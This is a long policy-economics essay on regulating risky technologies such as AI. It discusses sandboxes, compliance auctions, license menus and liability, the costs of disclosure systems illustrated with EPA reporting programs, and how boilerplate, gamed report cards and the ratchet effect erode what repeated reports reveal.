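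More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar test schemes, known as regulatory sandboxes, since Britain introduced one in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example. But in their model, they assume that harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users. A small test would offer much less protection against a product that one malicious user could turn into a weapon. If nobody can undo the initial release, the two-stage policy reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid it.

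### A prize for exceeding the minimum

Under a minimum safety standard, firms have no reason to do more than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes having developers compete for a reward as well. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, then submits it to the regulator, which rejects models below the standard and randomly pairs the rest. Both models in a pair may go on the market, but the developer of the more compliant one also receives the reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

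This is an *all-pay auction*, in which losers do not get their money back. A developer's spending beyond the minimum depends on how much it values the premium and on how many others value it less. Suppose developers' valuations are spread evenly from zero to $10 million. A developer that values the premium at $8 million has an 80 percent chance of winning and, by the model's formula, spends an extra $3.2 million on compliance. The average extra spending is about $1.7 million.

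In simulations, the auction raised compliance by about 20 percent and participation by up to 15 percentage points compared with a minimum standard alone. These gains depend on the assumptions that more spending reliably produces more compliance and that a given level of compliance costs every developer the same. In the model, developers differ in how much they value release and the premium, but not in how dangerous their products are. The auction is therefore a way to make the industry safer, but not to learn which firms are riskier.

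The regulator must be able to score every model's compliance on a common scale, using data comparable to the developers' own. Bornstein and colleagues suggest combining several measures into one score. A developer could then presumably win by improving whichever measure is easiest, even if another weakness matters more.

### Requirements that a menu cannot enforce

No menu of the kind Singh and colleagues study can enforce certain requirements without error. In their model, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers a choice of licenses. Each license caps the provider's earnings based on how its product performs on a sample of data. The regulator wants every compliant provider to find at least one license that more than repays the fee, and every non-compliant provider to find none.

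Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if no mixture of non-compliant products can count as compliant. (Mathematically, the set of non-compliant patterns of evidence must be closed and convex, which makes it a *credal set*.) Suppose a product must score above 88 percent on each of two safety tests. One product scores 100 and 80, and another scores 80 and 100, so both fail. A provider that switches between them at random averages 90 on each test and passes.

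The regulator cannot fix this by adjusting the licenses. Under any license, the switching provider's expected income is the average of what the two failing products would earn, so if it exceeds the fee, at least one failing product can also make a profit. If neither can, then a single product that honestly scores 90 on both tests cannot make a profit either, because its results look the same to the regulator as the switching provider's.

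Checklists of separate criteria usually have this problem, but a requirement on one average, such as a capability ceiling based on an average test score, does not. The regulator could require an average of 88 across the two tests, but would then have to accept the product that scores 100 and 80. Or it could keep the checklist and exclude every mixture of failing products, but that would also exclude some compliant ones.

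Singh and colleagues tested their licenses on two systems that tell land birds from water birds in photographs. The non-compliant system relied too much on the background. The compliant system earned a license worth 250, the maximum, against an entry fee of 15, while the non-compliant one never recovered its fee. The regulator needs to see only the systems' outputs, but the sample has to include the cases that matter. Most of the difference between the two systems came from unusual pictures, such as water birds on land. A failure too rare to appear in the sample would not affect either provider's license.

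### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

A regulator could respond to limited assets by requiring any firm that chooses option A to deposit the money first or buy insurance. Insurance works only if the insurer can tell the two types apart. Cover for a $200 million liability then costs a safer firm about $2 million and a riskier one about $20 million, so the menu still separates them. If all ten firms want cover and the insurer can't tell which are riskier, it has to charge each of them about $11 million. That is less than the $15 million gain, so all ten choose option A.

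Insurers can learn about their clients. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes how they set safety standards as a condition of cover, adjust premiums to risk and audit policyholders. A regulator that relied on insurers would in effect be delegating the inspection that the menu was supposed to avoid.

A catastrophe may cost more than even insurers can cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines inability to pay alongside other possible distortions in the AI industry, including competition for market share and overconfident founders. Overconfidence would make a menu of rules less effective even for firms with plenty of money.

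If the law caps liability below the harm, charging the maximum after every accident is not enough. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, the cap is $100 million, and a launch is worth $15 million to the firm and $30 million to society. Leaving aside the cost of research, the firm would launch at any accident risk below 15 percent, but the launch benefits society only if the risk is below 3 percent. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, show that a firm in this position always checks too little before launch.

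One proposal is to make the penalty for an accident depend on the evidence the firm had when it launched. A firm that did little research would pay the maximum, and one with strong evidence of safety would pay less. This gives firms a reason to keep researching. This penalty schedule can produce the same launch decisions as any reasonable menu of rules based on firms' private beliefs, so the regulator does not need to negotiate with firms before they start their research. It needs to see the evidence only if an accident happens.

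The model assumes that the regulator can then recover that evidence accurately, but a careless firm has an obvious reason to clean up its records. It also allows negative penalties, so the regulator might have to pay a careful firm whose product had just done serious damage, which would be hard to defend in public.

### Few firms and unequal treatment

Some menus need more firms than an industry has. An auction with only two developers has a single pair, who might agree not to compete for the premium. A menu based on liability can work with one firm, as Baron and Myerson's does, but the regulator still needs to know roughly what risks it might face. The regulator would need a long time to learn from accidents alone that the two types in the example have risks of 1 percent and 10 percent. Even if all ten firms released products at 8, only about one release in 18 would cause an accident.

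A menu gives every firm the same options, but some firms may be less able to use them. If option A requires a $200 million deposit, a safe startup with $20 million has to stay at 4, while a wealthy competitor with the same safety record can go to 8. The public may also object to a rule that appears to let rich companies buy permission to be dangerous.

Information rents are also likely to cause conflict, because the firms that receive them are often already doing well. When Ofgem adjusted the upfront rewards and penalties in its information quality incentive, British Gas Trading, which buys services from the electricity networks, became the first network user to appeal against one of Ofgem's price controls. The competition authority dismissed four of its five grounds but partly upheld the fifth, which challenged the adjustment. The decision reduced the networks' revenue by about £105 million,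 or less than 0.4 percent, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

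## Counting what a disclosure system costs, at first and later

Audits, menus and staged tests all need people to run them. In the ten-firm example, better-fitting limits could save up to $20 million per release, but the disclosure system needed to set them costs money to build and more money for each report.

The *fixed cost* of a disclosure system is the same however many reports firms file. The regulator has to write the rule, design a reporting format, build secure storage and hire people who can understand the reports. Firms have to learn the rule and may need to measure things they never measured before. The *per-report cost* is what the firm and the regulator together spend on preparing, checking and using one report. For a risky product, that includes testing, drafting, legal review and any audit.

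Writing a disclosure rule can be a large job in itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires big emitters and fuel suppliers to report every year under its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. According to EPA's *Information Collection Request for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), eight working groups prepared the rule, including one for the electronic reporting system. Staff held more than 100 meetings before proposing the rule, then received about 16,800 written comments. Nearly all of this work would have been needed even if half as many facilities had to report.

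Firms usually pay most of the cost of each report. EPA's Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) requires industrial plants to report each year on the toxic chemicals they use and manage, with one standard form per chemical. When EPA added a group of long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, it estimated that each extra form would take a plant 35.7 hours and cost it about $2,500, while EPA itself would spend only about $7.50. That is enough to store and publish a form, but hardly enough to check it. By comparison, a proper audit of a textile plant in Gujarat, where wages are far lower, cost about $800. A regulator that sets each firm's limit according to its report would have to spend much more on checking than EPA does for the TRI.

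The cost of exposing trade secrets is harder to estimate. If a competitor learns a useful method from a filing, the firm that filed loses and the competitor gains, so society loses less than the firm does. But the firm will consider its whole loss when deciding how much to reveal. The lasting harm to society is that firms may invest less in methods they can't keep secret.

### Subtracting what a threshold would cost

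A single ceiling also costs money, because someone has to choose it, test every product and catch the firms that exceed it. A threshold can also cost firms that fall below it. When EPA proposed the greenhouse gas rule, it expected about 30,000 facilities to have to work out whether the rule covered them, and about 13,000 to be covered, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell. The other 17,000 or so would have had to check even though they had nothing to report.

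Costs that firms would bear anyway do not count against disclosure. OpenAI, for example, was already reviewing its agents' past runs, apparently without any legal duty. A new reporting duty would add only the cost of the reports and of any extra checking it led to.

For the ten firms, suppose the two regimes cost the following amounts, which are invented like the rest of the example.

| Cost ($ million) | Single ceiling | Disclosure system | Extra cost of disclosure |
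|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's set-up | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Set-up at all ten firms together | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| Each firm's first report or test | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Each later report or test | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Disclosure adds $150 million in fixed costs, plus $8 million for each firm's first report and $4 million for each later one. The extra cost per report is well below the $20 million that perfectly fitted limits would save, so whether the system is worth building depends on how many releases follow. It also depends on the cost per report falling from $9 million to $5 million, which assumes that firms and regulators get better at reporting with practice.

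### How much faster repeat filers are

*TRI Reporting Burden Estimates* (Eustace, Cooper and Day, 2004) lists the government-approved estimates of the hours needed to do the calculations and fill in one TRI form.

| Type of chemical | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.0 hours | 25.2 hours |
| Persistent (stays in the environment and builds up in living things) | 69.0 hours | 47.1 hours |

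The estimated time for a first-year report on ordinary chemicals is the estimate for later years multiplied by 1.47, a ratio from the 1988 impact analysis for the original rule. Nobody had timed how much longer a first report takes.

Eustace and colleagues, working for an EPA contractor, also made their own estimates for each item on the form, relying on the judgment of three staff members with nearly 40 years of combined experience with plants and environmental rules. Seven items, such as the address, location and federal waste number, identify the plant. The team estimated that these take about 30 minutes in the first year and less than 2 minutes in later years, because plant staff can copy most of them from the last report. Estimating the plant's releases also gets faster, since staff already know where to find the data and how to interpret it.

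These savings depend on the plant keeping its old reports and not changing its operations much. An AI developer might release a very different product each time. It could reuse its testing software and its lawyers' knowledge of the rule, but it would still have to measure each new product's dangers.

A later EPA estimate covers all the work of reporting, including learning the rule, working out whether it applies and keeping records. *Revising TRI Burden to Ratio-Based Methodology* (Nielsen, Koehrn and colleagues, 2011) puts the time at 35.7 hours per form for an experienced filer and 2.1 times as much, or about 75 hours, for a first-time filer. At 2010 wages, a form costs a first-time filer roughly $3,700 and an experienced filer roughly $1,800. In the ten-firm example, the first report costs 1.8 times as much as a later one, which is between the two TRI ratios.

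The factor of 2.1 also comes from engineers' judgment. EPA considered checking its estimates with a representative survey, but did not want to give plants more paperwork. The US tax authority does use a survey to estimate how long individual tax returns take. Because EPA's method distinguishes only between first-time and experienced filers, it can't show whether the tenth report takes less time than the second. EPA still used 35.7 hours for the PFAS forms, but that figure doesn't measure whether plants had become faster since 2011.

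Official estimates can also fall without any saving. In 2004, the approved estimate of the time needed to complete a form on an ordinary chemical dropped from 47.1 hours to 25.2. Changes to the estimating method reduced the estimated total for the program by 49 percent. EPA staff had doubted the old figures because they dated from the start of the program and did not account for software that had since made filing easier.

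The new figures were partly a compromise. EPA had wanted to lower the estimate for ordinary chemicals further, and it left the estimate for persistent chemicals at 47.1 hours after trade associations argued that forms for those chemicals took longer. Eustace and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the two kinds of form took to complete.

### Equipment, practice and looser rules

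Reporting can become cheaper because firms have already bought the equipment, because their staff have had practice, or because the regulator asks for less. The first two savings come from routine, but the third usually comes from firms supplying less information.

EPA expected greenhouse gas reporting to cost the country $132 million in the first year and $89 million, about a third less, in each later year, according to *Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The public sector would bear $17 million of the first-year cost, or about 13 percent. EPA made these forecasts before anyone had filed a report, and the totals do not separate the cost of equipment from the cost of learning how to report.

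A much later estimate suggests that the spending on equipment did end. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), a proposal to end most of the program, puts the continuing capital cost at zero. Labor makes up 82 percent of the total, and operation and maintenance make up the rest. Any further savings would have to come mainly from staff working faster or from software doing part of their work.

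Some of the reductions came from changes to the rule before it took effect. The proposed version would have cost the private sector alone an estimated $160 million in the first year and $127 million in later years. In the final rule, EPA let carbon dioxide suppliers use the flow meters they already had instead of buying a different kind. It also dropped the proposed requirements for makers of cars and light trucks and shortened how long most firms had to keep records from five years to three.

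Some of these changes did not sacrifice information. EPA concluded that the existing meters were good enough, so requiring new ones would have been a waste. It dropped the requirements for cars because it expected to collect similar data under a separate rule, which moves the cost to that rule. The TRI's short form is a clearer example of reducing work by collecting less information. It takes 22.0 hours per chemical instead of 35.7, mainly because it asks for fewer details. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Proposed Rule* (2005) proposed revising the requirements again to reduce plants' work.

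Rules can also become stricter, so total costs can rise even if firms get faster with practice. Before 2024, greenhouse gas reporting cost firms an estimated $95.2 million a year. Two rules adopted in 2024 nearly tripled that estimate, almost entirely because of new requirements for oil and gas companies. Estimated reporting time rose from 1.21 million hours a year in 2009 to 2.6 million in EPA's 2025 figures.

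EPA's 2025 figures imply an average cost of about $90,000 a year for each oil and gas reporter covered by the suspension, and less than $10,000 for each of the other reporters. A firm's reporting costs can therefore depend far more on what the rule requires than on how many times the firm has reported before.

The same difficulty arises with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes American public companies assess their internal financial controls. In 2007, after larger companies had been complying for a few years, regulators replaced the auditing standard with a less demanding one. Any comparison of costs before and after that change mixes the effect of practice with the effect of the looser rule. Comparing new and experienced filers in the same year would be better, since both face the same requirements. The TRI estimates are in principle such a comparison, but they would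 be much more convincing if they were based on records of the time people actually spent.

### Why small firms pay more

A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a firm with fewer products to spread it over. In the ten-firm example, disclosure adds $10 million to each firm's set-up cost. Suppose a firm also pays three-quarters of the extra cost of its reports, which is $6 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. If disclosure is voluntary and the default ceiling is 4, a safer firm earns an extra $15 million on each release by proving it may go to 8.

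| Releases planned | Firm's extra earnings ($ million) | Firm's extra costs ($ million) | Gain from disclosing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 16 | –1 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| 3 | 45 | 22 | 23 |

A firm with only one release would rather stay at 4. Society then loses $80 million to avoid $18 million in extra costs for that firm's set-up and report. A legal duty to disclose would produce the report, but a small firm might respond by staying out of the market. The regulator could instead pay part of the set-up cost or supply free testing software. This help would be worthwhile here even if the regulator paid the full $10 million.

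Regulators often exempt small firms. EPA spared small engine makers most of the new greenhouse gas requirements, and most other facilities have to report only if they emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, pointed out that a threshold of 100,000 tons would have required 38 percent fewer facilities to report. By EPA's 2009 figures, coverage of emissions from the facilities themselves would have fallen only from 54 to 53 percent.

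Exempting small emitters from reporting works for greenhouse gases because a small emitter cannot do much harm. A small developer of a dangerous technology might be one of the riskier firms, so an exemption based on revenue or staff numbers could leave out exactly the reports the regulator needs. An exemption based on capability would make more sense, but the regulator would still need to measure every product's capability.

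Any cutoff also affects firms near it. Under section 404, companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million do not need an outside auditor to examine their controls. A company just below that value has a reason to stay there, because growing slightly would mean paying for the whole audit. A facility near EPA's reporting threshold might repeatedly drop out and return, and have to relearn the work each time, so EPA allowed facilities to stop reporting only after five years in a row below 25,000 tons.

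### Why disclosure about AI looks cheaper than it is

Disclosure appeals to lawmakers partly because it seems to need little from the government. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, explain that the agency can leave firms to collect the information. It can ask for everything "relevant" or "material" without understanding how the models work in detail. Disclosure also needs less political agreement. Lawmakers have to agree that police facial recognition does more harm than good to ban it, but they need only agree that the public should know about its use to make the police disclose it.

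Much of this advantage disappears if the agency intends to use the reports. It has to know enough about AI to ask for the right information, and it needs auditors or whistleblowers to find false statements and omissions. If private parties can sue over these failures, someone has to staff the tribunals. Guha and colleagues note that disclosure to investors benefits from shareholders who can afford to sue and analysts who turn complicated filings into a signal ordinary people can use. An AI regulator might have to do some of this work itself.

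Even a simple list can take a lot of effort. About 30 Stanford students spent more than a year compiling an inventory of how US federal agencies used AI. The government later ordered the agencies to publish their own inventories, but at best half of those with demonstrable uses of AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. In New York City, officials worried that a similar effort would cover every calculator and spreadsheet. Public bodies have struggled to agree on what to list, and companies with trade secrets to protect will probably raise more objections. Settling these definitions is part of the fixed cost, although a firm with an unusual product can reopen the argument later.

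The cost also depends heavily on what the law treats as one report. Guha and colleagues warn that duties to explain every prediction, or to value every piece of training data, could be prohibitively expensive. If a hypothetical system made 10 million predictions a day and each explanation cost one cent, the total would be $36.5 million a year. A single report on the whole system would avoid that expense. Some information, such as a reliable forecast of a new system's effects, may be impossible to obtain however much a firm spends, and a duty to provide it would mostly produce guesses.

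In an earlier draft, Guha and colleagues wrote that no American agency was well placed or well enough funded to audit AI systems. An agency starting from that position would need to spend a lot on expert staff, but not all of that spending would be a cost of disclosure, because enforcing a capability ceiling also requires experts who can test what a product can do. A comparison of disclosure with a ceiling should count only the additional experts needed to judge each firm's own costs and risks.

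### What closing a system saves

Fixed costs matter again when a government considers ending a disclosure system. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most industries and suspend it until 2034 for most of the oil and gas industry. It estimated that firms would save $303 million a year. Six months earlier, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2025) had put the program's cost at $46 million a year, or more than $690 million in total. The 2024 rules cannot explain the whole difference, because even without them the September estimate is about twice the earlier annual figure.

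EPA rightly did not count money already spent on equipment as a saving, because firms cannot get it back. But it also left out what oil and gas companies might have to spend to rebuild their systems for 2034. It acknowledged that it had no estimate of those costs and might therefore be overstating the savings in that year.

The climate policy group C2ES (2025) said that the $303 million "almost certainly overestimates" the benefit to industry, partly because of these restart costs and partly because firms would still have to report to other agencies, states and export markets. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University objected that EPA had ignored the savings from having one national system. R Street argued that firms were already set up to comply and would probably keep the workers who prepare the reports. Firms would still benefit if those workers could do other useful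 work instead, but R Street argued more convincingly that other reporting duties would take up much of the time saved.

Supporters of the proposal thought the program was not worth continuing. In comments published by the South Carolina Attorney General, a group of states said the program's costs substantially outweighed its benefits. In comments published by the Heritage Foundation, Furchtgott-Roth argued that nobody had a legitimate reliance interest (a legal claim that people have reasonably planned around an existing rule) that should stop EPA.

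The regulator should decide whether to keep a system by comparing its future costs and benefits. Past spending, whatever its legal weight, is not in itself an economic reason to keep it. Because the fixed cost has already been spent, a system that was not worth building can still be worth keeping. In the ten-firm example, closing the disclosure system after the first round would save $4 million on each later report but would not recover any of the $150 million. A later government that wanted to restore the system might have to spend much of that again. Similarly, R Street argued that firms may be reluctant to dismiss staff if they expect the duty to return.

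EPA had not made a final decision by late October 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, and a second extension moved it to March 2027. The agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and could not get its electronic reporting tool ready by October, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). EPA had also lost nearly a quarter of its workforce since January 2025. Two environmental groups sued over the second extension, and some businesses had asked EPA to keep all or part of the program.

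Colorado, which used to rely on the federal tool for its own reporting program, had to produce separate workbooks and a form. National Law Review advised the more than 8,000 facilities in the federal program to keep collecting data in case the deadlines held. Facilities that do so still pay for much of the reporting work, even though EPA was not ready to receive the results.

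## What repetition does to the information

Even if a report costs less to produce each year, it is worth having only if the regulator still learns something from it. With repeated reporting, the regulator can compare each new report with earlier ones and with those of other firms. But over time firms can also learn which words and figures satisfy the regulator, and the regulator may stop paying attention.

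### Comparing a firm with its own past

A plant's report of 500 pounds of emissions is hard to judge without earlier reports. If the plant reported 50 pounds the year before, the regulator should probably ask why. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists several automatic checks on toxic release reports. The agency looks for large changes in a plant's reported quantities, identical quantities that recur for more than two years, and figures that differ from what the plant told other EPA programs. A firm that files one false figure therefore has to keep its later reports and other filings consistent with it.

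Changes in wording can be as informative as changes in figures. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. One example is Baxter, a medical products company that had filed much the same annual report for years. Its February 2010 report used the word "recall" 50 percent more often than the previous one and warned that further charges for its infusion pumps might be "substantial". The share price did not react. About two months later, newspapers reported a federal clampdown on such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares lost more than 20 percent in two weeks.

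This pattern held across the market. Changes in a company's report predicted its later profits and bankruptcies, and 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone. An investor who bought companies with unchanged reports and bet against the others would have earned an extra 4 to 7 percent a year, or over 22 percent by looking only at the section on risks. The profits existed because most investors did not compare the texts. Companies print last year's figures beside this year's in their financial tables but don't do the same with the text. A regulator could fix that cheaply by requiring firms to mark every change since their last report.

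Disclosures are easier to compare if everyone uses the same format. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, studied over 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States. After countries made common international accounting standards compulsory, annual reports contained more information and less boilerplate (generic text that almost any company could have written).

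A standard form can also preserve a mistake. On EPA's toxic release form, plants must report all chromium compounds as one total, although hexavalent chromium causes cancer and trivalent chromium does not. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found that EPA staff had discussed this problem for years without solving it.

### Comparing firms with one another

A regulator with reports from several firms can also estimate how much of a firm's cost was avoidable. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985), the price a regulated monopoly receives depends on the costs of identical firms rather than its own.

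Suppose five firms have to run the same safety test and spend $4, $5, $6, $6 and $9 million on it (invented figures). If the regulator lets each firm recover its own cost, the $9 million firm gets all of its money back and has no reason to spend less. If each firm instead recovers the average cost of the other four, that firm gets $5.25 million and bears the remaining $3.75 million. It can't raise its allowance by inflating its costs, and it keeps every dollar it saves. In Shleifer's model, each firm then reduces its costs to the efficient level.

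The scheme can work for firms that differ, provided the regulator can observe the differences and allow for them. Shleifer compares it to American Medicare, which pays hospitals a set rate for each group of diagnoses. But the $9 million firm's product may really be harder to test, and if the regulator can't see that, it will penalize the firm for its technology. The ten firms in the running example differ in a hidden way, so applying one yardstick to all of them could easily be unfair to half.

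Firms that expect the regulator to compare them may also agree to inflate their costs, which is easier if there are few of them and they report every year. Chong and Huet (2006) model two identical firms that face the same yardstick repeatedly. They find that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a firm that tells the truth.

### How boilerplate accumulates

Comparisons are of little use if firms write nothing specific. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) measured how the text of American annual reports changed between 1996 and 2013, using 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies.

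| Measure | What it counts | Median report | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies that year | 29% of words | Amount tripled |
| Stickiness | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the same company's last report | 67% of words | Amount tripled |
| Redundancy | Words in sentences that appear elsewhere in the same report | 6% of words | Amount quadrupled |
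| Specificity | Particular people, places, organizations, times and numbers | 51 per 1,000 words | Fell |
| Hard information | Numbers, leaving out dates and section numbers | 18 per 1,000 words | Fell |

Over the same period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Changes in the companies, such as their size or complexity, do not explain these trends. Almost all the growth came from three subjects on which regulators had introduced new requirements: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. Companies to which a requirement was less relevant also wrote more, often in especially generic language.

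Some of the extra text was useful. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, the three researchers' summary of their work on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the new sections on internal controls and fair value did not seem to tell investors anything new, but the sections on risk did. Cohen and colleagues also found that the most valuable changes were in the risk sections. So a section can be mostly boilerplate and still be useful for the few sentences that change.

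Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study. The measures describe the text, not how useful readers found it. Even so, new requirements came with more boilerplate in the 10-K study and less in the international evidence. One possible reason is that an accounting standard requires particular facts, whereas a firm can satisfy a duty to discuss its "risks" with a list copied from a competitor.

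### Better figures without better safety

A firm can improve a reported number by making its product safer or by changing what goes into the number. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied this problem in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish how many patients died after bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than the states' databases did. A surgeon could therefore get a better score by turning away people who were sicker than their records suggested.

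Dranove and colleagues used insurance records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in these two states with changes elsewhere. They looked separately at bypass patients and at everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a hospital has little control over who arrives with a heart attack. Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent healthier relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their use of hospitals in the previous year, but heart attack patients did not.

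Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point, and earlier studies had taken similar declines as evidence of better care. But sicker heart attack patients did worse, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent. The report cards had some benefits, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues caution that they had at most four years of data after publication began, so they could not measure slower improvements in surgery.

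The heart attack patients exposed the problem because the hospitals had not selected them. A regulator of a risky technology can likewise draw a random sample of a product's actual uses instead of relying on cases the developer picked.

Public officials can distort the figures too. Restaurants in Los Angeles County start with 100 points and lose some for each violation an inspector finds, but the public sees only a letter grade. Suspiciously many restaurants score exactly 90, the lowest A. In 2017 the county added a 3-point penalty for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that when this penalty could lower a restaurant's grade, inspectors became 46 percent more likely to record a violation as the milder, 2-point kind. A capability threshold would create a similar temptation for whoever scores the tests.

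The evidence on toxic releases is mixed. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings. They also checked the reports against Benford's law. Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers in many large data sets begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern. This suggests inaccurate reporting, though not necessarily dishonesty, because plants often estimate their releases with rough formulas.

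Data don't have to get worse as reporting becomes routine. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found that reports on lead became more accurate after a new EPA rule took effect in 2001, even though the risk of an audit and the expected penalties had apparently fallen. They attribute the improvement to the rule, which led plants to invest in better reporting, and to greater public awareness of lead's dangers.

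### When the regulator stops reading

While investigating cancer risks from air pollution, ProPublica's journalists noticed alarming reports from a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon. The plant had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016, and more than 5,000 pounds in each of the next three years. None of the 39 people one reporter interviewed, including workers at the plant, had heard about the increase.

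The reports were wrong because Boeing had started counting the chromium it bought without subtracting what stayed on its aircraft or in its pollution controls. EPA staff had noticed the figures and contacted the plant, which told them the data were accurate, and the agency apparently did not pursue the matter further. Oregon's regulator had much lower figures, because it makes plants show their calculations and then checks them. When ProPublica contacted the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk, 109 replied, and 29 percent of those admitted errors. Companies are probably quicker to correct an overstatement than an understatement, so the true share may be higher.

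A regulator can also ask for more reports than it can read. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a new system for reporting AI incidents start with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made the important reports hard to find among the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency can study 200 reports a year. Under a narrow definition, it receives 100 reports, 20 of them serious, and studies them all. Under a broad definition, it receives 2,000 reports, 30 of them serious, and if it studies 200 at random, it can expect to find three of the serious ones.

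A narrow definition, however, leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, which account for the other ten serious reports in the example. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want agencies to review the reports often and widen the criteria when they find a gap. They also warn of *reporting fatigue*, which sets in when firms have to describe the same event to several systems, and recommend consolidating the systems.

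Reading reports properly is expensive. The US government's cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits probably far exceed that cost. They also cite the criticism that governments may practice "transparency washing", collecting disclosures without achieving real change. They suggest planning in advance how officials will analyze and act on reports.

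### The ratchet effect

If the regulator does read the reports, firms may have a reason to withhold good news. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safeguard costs some firms $4 million a year and others $7 million, and only the firms know which they are. The regulator offers a $6 million tax credit to any firm that adopts the safeguard. If the offer lasts only one year, low-cost firms accept and gain $2 million, and high-cost firms decline, so the regulator learns each firm's cost.

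Suppose the regulator requires every firm that adopted the safeguard in the first year to use it again in the second, without a credit. A low-cost firm that accepts the offer gains $2 million in the first year and loses $4 million in the second, so it does better to decline and pass for a high-cost firm. No firm adopts the safeguard, and the regulator learns nothing. This is the *ratchet effect*, in which firms hide their low costs because the regulator would use that information to tighten later rules.

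*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyzes a two-period model of this kind, in which a central planner cannot promise how it will revise a factory's incentives. To get the factory to reveal that it is productive, the planner may have to offer more in the first period than would be best if there were no second period. In the safeguard example, the first-year credit would have to exceed $8 million. But a credit that large would also attract high-cost firms, which could make over $1 million in profit and withdraw their products before the requirement began.

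The ratchet effect applies more to costs than to risk. In the ten-firm example, a firm that shows its product is safe gets a looser limit, so it has no reason to hide the evidence. But a firm that discovers a cheap way to make a dangerous product safer may well keep quiet about it, even though the regulator would particularly want other firms to learn of it.

### Committing to a rule for several years

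The regulator can try to solve this by promising not to tighten the rule. If it commits to paying the $6 million credit in both years, a low-cost firm gains $4 million in total by accepting and reveals its costs immediately. But the regulator must then keep paying for a safeguard it could simply demand, and firms know it will be tempted to break its promise. Fiocco and Strausz (2014) call the ratchet effect one of the major practical problems in regulation over time. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003) report in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* that even British regulatory contracts, which are unusually long, typically last no more than five to seven years.

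A promise of that length could be very costly for a technology that changes within months. Suppose the regulator fixes the ten firms' limits at 8 and 4, and the best level for every firm then falls by 1 each year as people find new ways to misuse the products. If each firm makes one release a year, the loss per release is zero in the first year and then $5, $20, $45 and $80 million in the next four. With a single ceiling that the regulator resets every year, the loss is $20 million per release. The fixed individual limits therefore lose slightly less over four years, $70 million per firm against $80 million, but much more over five, $150 million against $100 million. If the best levels fell by 2 a year, even a three-year promise would be too long.

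As a compromise, the regulator could promise only not to use a firm's own cost reports against that firm for a few years. It could still tighten the rule after an accident, or if outside researchers found a new danger. It would be hard to prove afterward which evidence prompted the change, so the regulator would have to publish its reasons.

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche propose a remedy that works without any long-term promise. If firms' costs tend to rise and fall together, the regulator can check each firm's report against the other's. A firm that reports high costs gets a bonus if its rival also reports high costs, and pays a penalty if its rival reports low costs.

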